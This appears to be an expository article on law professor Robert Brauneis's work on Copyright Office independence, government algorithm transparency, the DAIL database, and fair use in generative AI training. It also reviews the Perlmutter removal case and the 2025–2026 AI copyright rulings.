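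Brauneis replied that copyright had once mainly concerned business insiders, but that individuals had since organized and were being heard at the Office. He mentioned the recent fight over two online piracy bills. His answer is fair for a bill that alarms millions of internet users, but a technical exception for blind readers is less likely to attract wide public attention. In that case, a second official who can say no may matter more.

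Pallante herself acknowledged that the Library had given the Office "a form of shelter" and that several Librarians had mostly left its legal and policy work alone. The *Dissenting Views* (2017) from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office credited Carla Hayden, who became Librarian in 2016, with making modernization a priority. If poor management had caused the Office's computer problems, a better Librarian might fix them without a new agency.

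Libraries also worry about their collections. Applicants send the Office copies of their works, and many of these go to the Library. The Association of Research Libraries warned in *Fast-Tracking H.R. 6028 Can Threaten Copyright Deposit & the Public Interest* (2025) that separation could disrupt this arrangement. The arrangement also has drawbacks. Kupferschmid had told the committee that many newspapers no longer registered because the Library insisted on microfilm. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gave a principled reason for keeping the Office where it is, that copyright exists to promote knowledge and culture, but wondered whether this was still realistic.

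### The attempt to remove the Register

The legal question Brauneis had raised became urgent in May 2025, when President Trump dismissed Hayden and, two days later, the administration tried to dismiss the Register, Shira Perlmutter. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian without seeking Senate confirmation. In *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*, House Democrats Morelle and Raskin (2026) wrote that the attempt to remove Perlmutter was seemingly a response to the Office's report on generative AI training.

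Perlmutter sued, and on September 10, 2025, a divided D.C. Circuit panel let her stay in office during her appeal (*Perlmutter v. Blanche*). According to SCOTUSblog, Judge Justin Walker reasoned in dissent that even if the Register was labeled legislative, she worked in the Library of Congress, which was part of the executive branch. In the *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), the Solicitor General also called her an executive officer and asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

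Brauneis's 2015 testimony partly supports each side. He told Congress that under the court rulings the Library and the Office were in the executive branch, as the government now argues. But he described a chain in which the President controls the Librarian and the Librarian can remove the Register. This leaves open whether the President can remove the Register directly, or appoint an acting Librarian without the Senate. Morelle and Raskin argue that the President can do neither. They rely on *Ex parte Hennen* (1839), in which the Supreme Court held that a President who does not appoint an officer has no power to remove that officer. In their view, a President who wants a new Register should nominate a Librarian, who could make the change once confirmed. They go further than Brauneis did by calling the Register a legislative officer.

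The Supreme Court put off the government's request until it had decided two other cases about the President's removal power, *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*, then refused the request on June 30, 2026. Mount (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* that this was not a ruling on the merits. The government has since urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* gives October 30, 2026 as the end of briefing. Perlmutter remains Register, and the appeal is undecided.

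A bill that the House passed on June 8, 2026, H.R. 6028, may settle the matter for future Registers. It would largely separate the Office from the Library. Congressional leaders would appoint the Librarian, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026), and the President would choose the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. Brauneis proposed a similar division in 2015, but he also wanted the Office's advice to be free from presidential control, which the bill alone would not ensure. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that a presidential appointment would make the Office much more political. In *Separation of Copyright (and Library) Powers*, Reid thought that members of Congress had not fully worked through the tradeoffs.

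Morelle spoke in favor of the bill in the House three months before he and Raskin filed their brief. The two positions are consistent because the brief is about who can remove the Register under current law, and the bill would change that law. Robertson (2026) reported on June 26 that the Senate had not yet taken up the bill, in *US House approves standalone copyright office; Senate future unclear*.

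## From government algorithms to generative AI

Brauneis began studying artificial intelligence several years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, starting with software that governments use to make predictions about people. Some courts, for example, use a program to score how likely a defendant is to miss trial or commit another crime if released. Brauneis said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023) that most governments cannot build these tools themselves, so they hire contractors. Contractors that hope to sell the same tools elsewhere want to keep the workings secret, so a defendant may be jailed before trial partly because of a score that nobody will explain.

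### Forty-two requests for records

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, tested how much an ordinary citizen could find out about such programs. They filed 42 requests for government documents under open-records laws in 23 states, asking about six predictive programs. Some of the programs came from companies and others from nonprofits or partnerships with academics. Brauneis and Goodman chose the most widely used and best-reviewed programs rather than seeking out the worst cases.

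They wanted to know what policy choices each program contained, and whether it was useful and fair. A score for defendants, for instance, reflects someone's decision about how many harmless people a court should hold to prevent one crime. In almost every case, the agencies did not supply enough information to answer these questions.

Trade secrecy explained part of this, because agencies and contractors claimed it too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman did not think it was the biggest obstacle. A citizen can usually judge a program without seeing its code if the agency can say what the program should predict, how the contractor developed it and how well it has worked. But an open-records law covers only the documents an agency has, so it is little help if the agency never recorded this information or never got it from the contractor. Brauneis and Goodman listed eight kinds of information that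 agencies should have on file. They also wanted contractors to tell agencies more, and courts to treat trade secrecy as a narrow exception.

The study measured openness and not accuracy. A secret program may predict well, but outsiders have no way to know.

### A database that starts with the complaint

In about 2021, Brauneis looked for a resource that tracked AI lawsuits from the day they were filed. Services such as Westlaw report judges' opinions, and he thought a lawyer who waited for a published decision might be a year or two behind. He found nothing suitable, so he built DAIL with a few colleagues and many law students. Students in his course "Law in the Algorithmic Society" help add cases, and the public can suggest others.

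George Washington University's *DAIL* describes a broad database of cases, including ones about algorithms in hiring, credit and criminal sentencing and about accidents involving self-driving cars. It includes disputes over whether an AI can be an author or inventor, but leaves out ordinary patent suits over AI technology. Cases stay in the database even without a published decision, which matters because many suits settle.

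DAIL held about 260 cases in March 2026, about 40 of them over the use of copyrighted works to train generative models, according to Dempsey (2026) in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The second figure looks low compared with the count kept by the law professor Edward Lee, whose website tracks only copyright suits against AI companies. Lee (2025) told a Senate committee in July 2025 that 44 were pending. Bruni reported in *Training on Trial* that Lee's site showed nearly 100 by the end of March 2026, most of them about training. The two projects may count combined suits differently, or DAIL's students may have fallen behind. DAIL is more useful for the range of cases it covers than for counting training cases.

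### The photocopied novel

Copyright owners had filed about twenty suits against generative AI developers when Brauneis (2024) gave his view of the litigation in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*. The article opens volume 48 of the *Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts*.

Brauneis thought that developers who download works and store them on their servers for training almost certainly infringe copyright unless the copying is fair use. He set aside cases in which a chatbot repeats a song lyric or news article nearly word for word, since those are plain infringements and developers want to prevent them anyway. The harder question was whether the developer of a commercial model may copy whatever it likes if the model's output is not substantially similar to any work it was trained on.

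Brauneis was more lenient about experiments. Investors are unlikely to pay for licenses to millions of works before anyone has shown that a method works, so he had some sympathy for developers who copy to find out. Bloomberg had argued in one suit that it trained its language model only for internal research. He thought that, if true, this would weigh heavily in favor of fair use. This leaves the practical problem of whether a developer whose experiment succeeds must then pay for the works it has already copied.

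He compared a developer training AI for commercial use with a human author. Brauneis saw no reasonable reading of fair use that would let a writer photocopy a library's entire copy of Rachel Louise Snyder's novel *What We've Lost Is Nothing* to study it, even if the writer truthfully swore never to publish anything similar. Authors normally buy the books they learn from or borrow copies that a library has bought. Fair use only partly protects universities. When publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 excerpts given to students, the court found that 37 were fair use and 11 were not, and the university never tried to defend copying a whole book. Brauneis asked why developers should have a general right to copy in order to learn if people don't.

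The comparison is strongest against a developer that downloads pirated books, which is close to what the writer did at the photocopier. It is weaker against one that buys and scans a book, because that developer has paid the author as much as any reader would.

### The case for non-expressive use

Matthew Sag, a law professor, coined the term "non-expressive use" in 2009. Copyright protects expression, so in his view a computer that processes a work without passing its expression on to a new audience does not interfere with the copyright owner's rights. Courts had accepted a similar argument for Google's book search, which scanned millions of books and let researchers trace, for example, when Americans switched from writing "the United States are" to "the United States is". Sag argued that the same principle covers generative AI, as long as the output is not substantially similar to the original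 expression in the training works.

Oren Bracha went further, arguing that training does not infringe at all. He compared a copy that nobody will ever experience to a book used as a doorstop. Brauneis replied that the only test under the Copyright Act is whether a person could perceive the work from the copy, and that anyone with access to a developer's server could read the files on it.

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made a more practical argument in "Fair Learning", that a machine cannot extract the unprotected parts of a work without also copying the protected parts. For example, a company teaching a car to recognize stop signs needs photographs of the signs, but has no interest in how the photographer composed them. According to Bruni, they also warned that the cost of negotiating so many licenses would hold back innovation. However, they thought fair use should be a much harder question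 when a system learns to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande, so they only partly disagree with Brauneis.

### Three meanings of "expression"

Brauneis thought that the argument for non-expressive use drew much of its force from switching between three meanings of "expression".

Brauneis used the term "constitutive expression" for the individual creative choices in a work, such as the misspellings George Saunders gives the fox who narrates *Fox 8*. A use is non-expressive in this sense if the user does not care about those choices. In *Sega v. Accolade*, for example, a game company copied Sega's code only to learn how a cartridge communicates with the console, and the court found fair use.

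OpenAI had told the Copyright Office that an image model learns in a similar way, picking up the idea of "cup-ness" from many pictures of cups. Brauneis looked at LAION, the collection of captioned images that Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. Its pictures of cups included an impressionist oil painting and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup, and the captions named the artists, many of them alive. A developer interested only in what cups look like would not have needed the sketch. Brauneis and a student also counted the words in the captions of an earlier LAION set. Apart from articles and prepositions, the most common word was "stock", as in stock photographs, which image generators are likely to replace.

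This is his best evidence, and it rebuts the claim that models learn only facts. Bracha made a subtler argument, that a model takes patterns common to many works rather than the content of any one of them. Brauneis replied that human authors also remember patterns and still have to pay for their books. But he accepted that anyone may borrow a single creative choice on its own. Showing that a model learns an artist's choices therefore defeats one excuse for copying the pictures, but doesn't show that the artist owns what the model learned.

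He used "actionable expression" to mean enough of those choices to make a new work substantially similar to the old one. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), Judge Learned Hand held that a film had taken too little from a play to infringe when it borrowed the story of a secret marriage joining a Jewish and an Irish Catholic family. A model with dissimilar output does not use actionable expression either, but the same is true of the writer at the photocopier, who gets no exemption. If avoiding actionable expression were enough for fair use, anyone could copy anything in order to learn from it.

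Felt expression is the pleasure or other aesthetic reaction that a work produces. Brauneis agreed that a reader cannot avoid reacting to a novel, while a computer, as far as anyone knows, cannot react at all. But he argued that this difference should not matter in law, because Congress called the first copyright statute, in 1790, an act "for the encouragement of learning", and people learn from stories and paintings while enjoying them. In his view, training a model on a novel therefore does not use the novel for a wholly new, or "transformative", purpose that would favor fair use.

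He also worried that if the law exempted only machine learners, because they feel nothing, training a machine would be cheaper than educating a person for the same work. Today's authors would then help finance their own replacement. Licensing could account for the difference between machine and human learners more fairly. Stability AI trained a music generator on songs licensed through the platform Audiosparx, where about 10 percent of creators initially opted out. Brauneis expected that the others were paid far less for training than they would be for the use of a song in a film.

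### Is training like reading?

Another defense is that a computer processing a text is only reading it, which needs no permission. The computer has to make a copy first, but on this view the copy is a technicality.

Brauneis replied that copyright does not restrict reading and listening partly because human memory is poor. If people could recall every page perfectly after one look, showing someone a book would be much the same as giving them a copy, and the law would probably treat the two alike. AI training far exceeds what a reader can do. By one unofficial estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in three months on about 10 trillion words, which would take a person about 76,000 years to read. People could not analyze so much text so consistently without copies to return to.

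He added that people who put work online for free usually want something from the audience. A musician hopes listeners will like a song, remember it and buy a concert ticket. A training program does none of this, so the musician gets nothing back.

This argument is in some tension with the rest of the article. Brauneis stressed how much machines resemble human learners when he discussed the photocopied novel, but in answering this defense he stressed how little they resemble human readers. The two positions are compatible because each answers a different argument for an exemption, but they show that the comparison with people cannot settle the question by itself. Someone who cares most about cheap access to knowledge could accept all his distinctions and still want training to be fair use.

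### Two premises

His premise that machines feel nothing matters more to his opponents' argument than to his own. If a model did enjoy novels, the defense that training is non-expressive because machines don't experience the works would fail. His reply about reading would be somewhat weaker, but the points about memory and scale would remain. He also noted that people may see some of the works during training, which would weaken that defense even if machines have no feelings.

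His other premise was that verbatim output would become rare. In one experiment he cited, researchers made 175 million targeted attempts to extract training images and obtained 94 near-identical copies. The authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* could extract no more than 50 words of their books from its Llama model, according to LLRX's *Fair Use in the Age of AI*. However, Brauneis also cited research that had consistently found memorized content in generative models, in amounts that depended on the model and the method. A low figure for one model and a few books is therefore weak evidence about other models and books.

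If Brauneis was too optimistic, developers would be worse off, since near-verbatim copies infringe whether or not his theory is right. The remedies available to a winning plaintiff could also change, because he opposed court orders to destroy models except perhaps where a model had memorized substantial numbers of works. He preferred damages set at a reasonable license fee, which need not be the price of a single book.

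### The Copyright Office and the first rulings

The Copyright Office adopted part of his argument in May 2025, in the draft report on AI training that House Democrats later linked to the attempt to remove Perlmutter. It rejected the comparison with human learning and quoted Brauneis's statement that training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not, so it did not share his general conclusion. Some critics thought even this position went too far, and Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* called the draft rushed.

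In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training AI with books. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on June 25. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) reported that both judges found the training highly transformative. That finding contradicts Brauneis's view that learning from a book is one of the purposes the book already serves.

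Alsup accepted the analogy that Brauneis had rejected, comparing Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He allowed Anthropic to scan the many books it had bought, but not to download millions more from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Brauneis had warned that if training were merely reading, the use of pirated copies would not matter, because reading a pirated book is lawful, but Alsup avoided that result. Under his ruling, a developer that buys its books pays authors the price of one copy, which is roughly what they get from a human reader but less than the license fee Brauneis had in mind.

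Chhabria was closer to Brauneis on expression. He rejected Meta's claim that it had used only the functional elements of the books, because word choice and word order are how authors express themselves. He also thought that teaching a child to write was a poor comparison for a product that lets one person generate countless competing books. But he gave most weight to the effect on the market, which Brauneis had discussed only briefly. He thought a flood of AI-written books could harm authors by diluting the market, even if none resembled an existing book. The plaintiffs had offered no real evidence of this, and Meta won. Alsup had found the same theory too speculative.

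The market dilution theory could help authors more than Brauneis's own argument, but it is in tension with one of his examples. He imagined a writer who learns from an illegal copy of *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and publishes a dissimilar novel that costs Hemingway's estate $500,000 in sales. Brauneis thought the estate should recover no more than its profit on one copy. He was discussing damages, not fair use, but a court that adopted the dilution theory would have to explain why sales lost to dissimilar books count when deciding fair use but not when calculating damages.

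In an article published in March 2026, Brauneis told Dempsey that he still did not consider generative AI training to be fair use, though he acknowledged that the two courts had taken the opposite view. He expected the dispute to last another four or five years and guessed that it would reach the Supreme Court.

### The first appeal

By then he had also joined a brief in another court, in Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct startup. Ross had built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool partly on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of each opinion written by editors at Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Thomson Reuters won in a Delaware federal court in February 2025, and the judge let Ross appeal early because the questions were hard. In November 2025, fifteen professors signed *Brief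 for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), which supported Thomson Reuters.

The appeal raised a question close to the one in Brauneis's article. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Ross asked whether fair use protected internal training that led only to non-infringing output. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross. It was the first U.S. appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

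Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that training was only an intermediate step toward a product that competed with Westlaw, and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026). The court agreed with Brauneis that a developer cannot excuse its copying just by keeping the copied text out of its output. But Ross's tool did not generate new text, and it served the same customers as Westlaw. The developer of a chatbot trained on novels has a better claim to a new purpose, because a chatbot is a different product from a novel. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

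Outside groups disagreed about how far the decision reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and objected to the finding that the headnotes were protected. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California, where Alsup and Chhabria ruled. Dozens of other generative AI suits were moving toward rulings in April 2026, according to Dunning and Bepko's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026).
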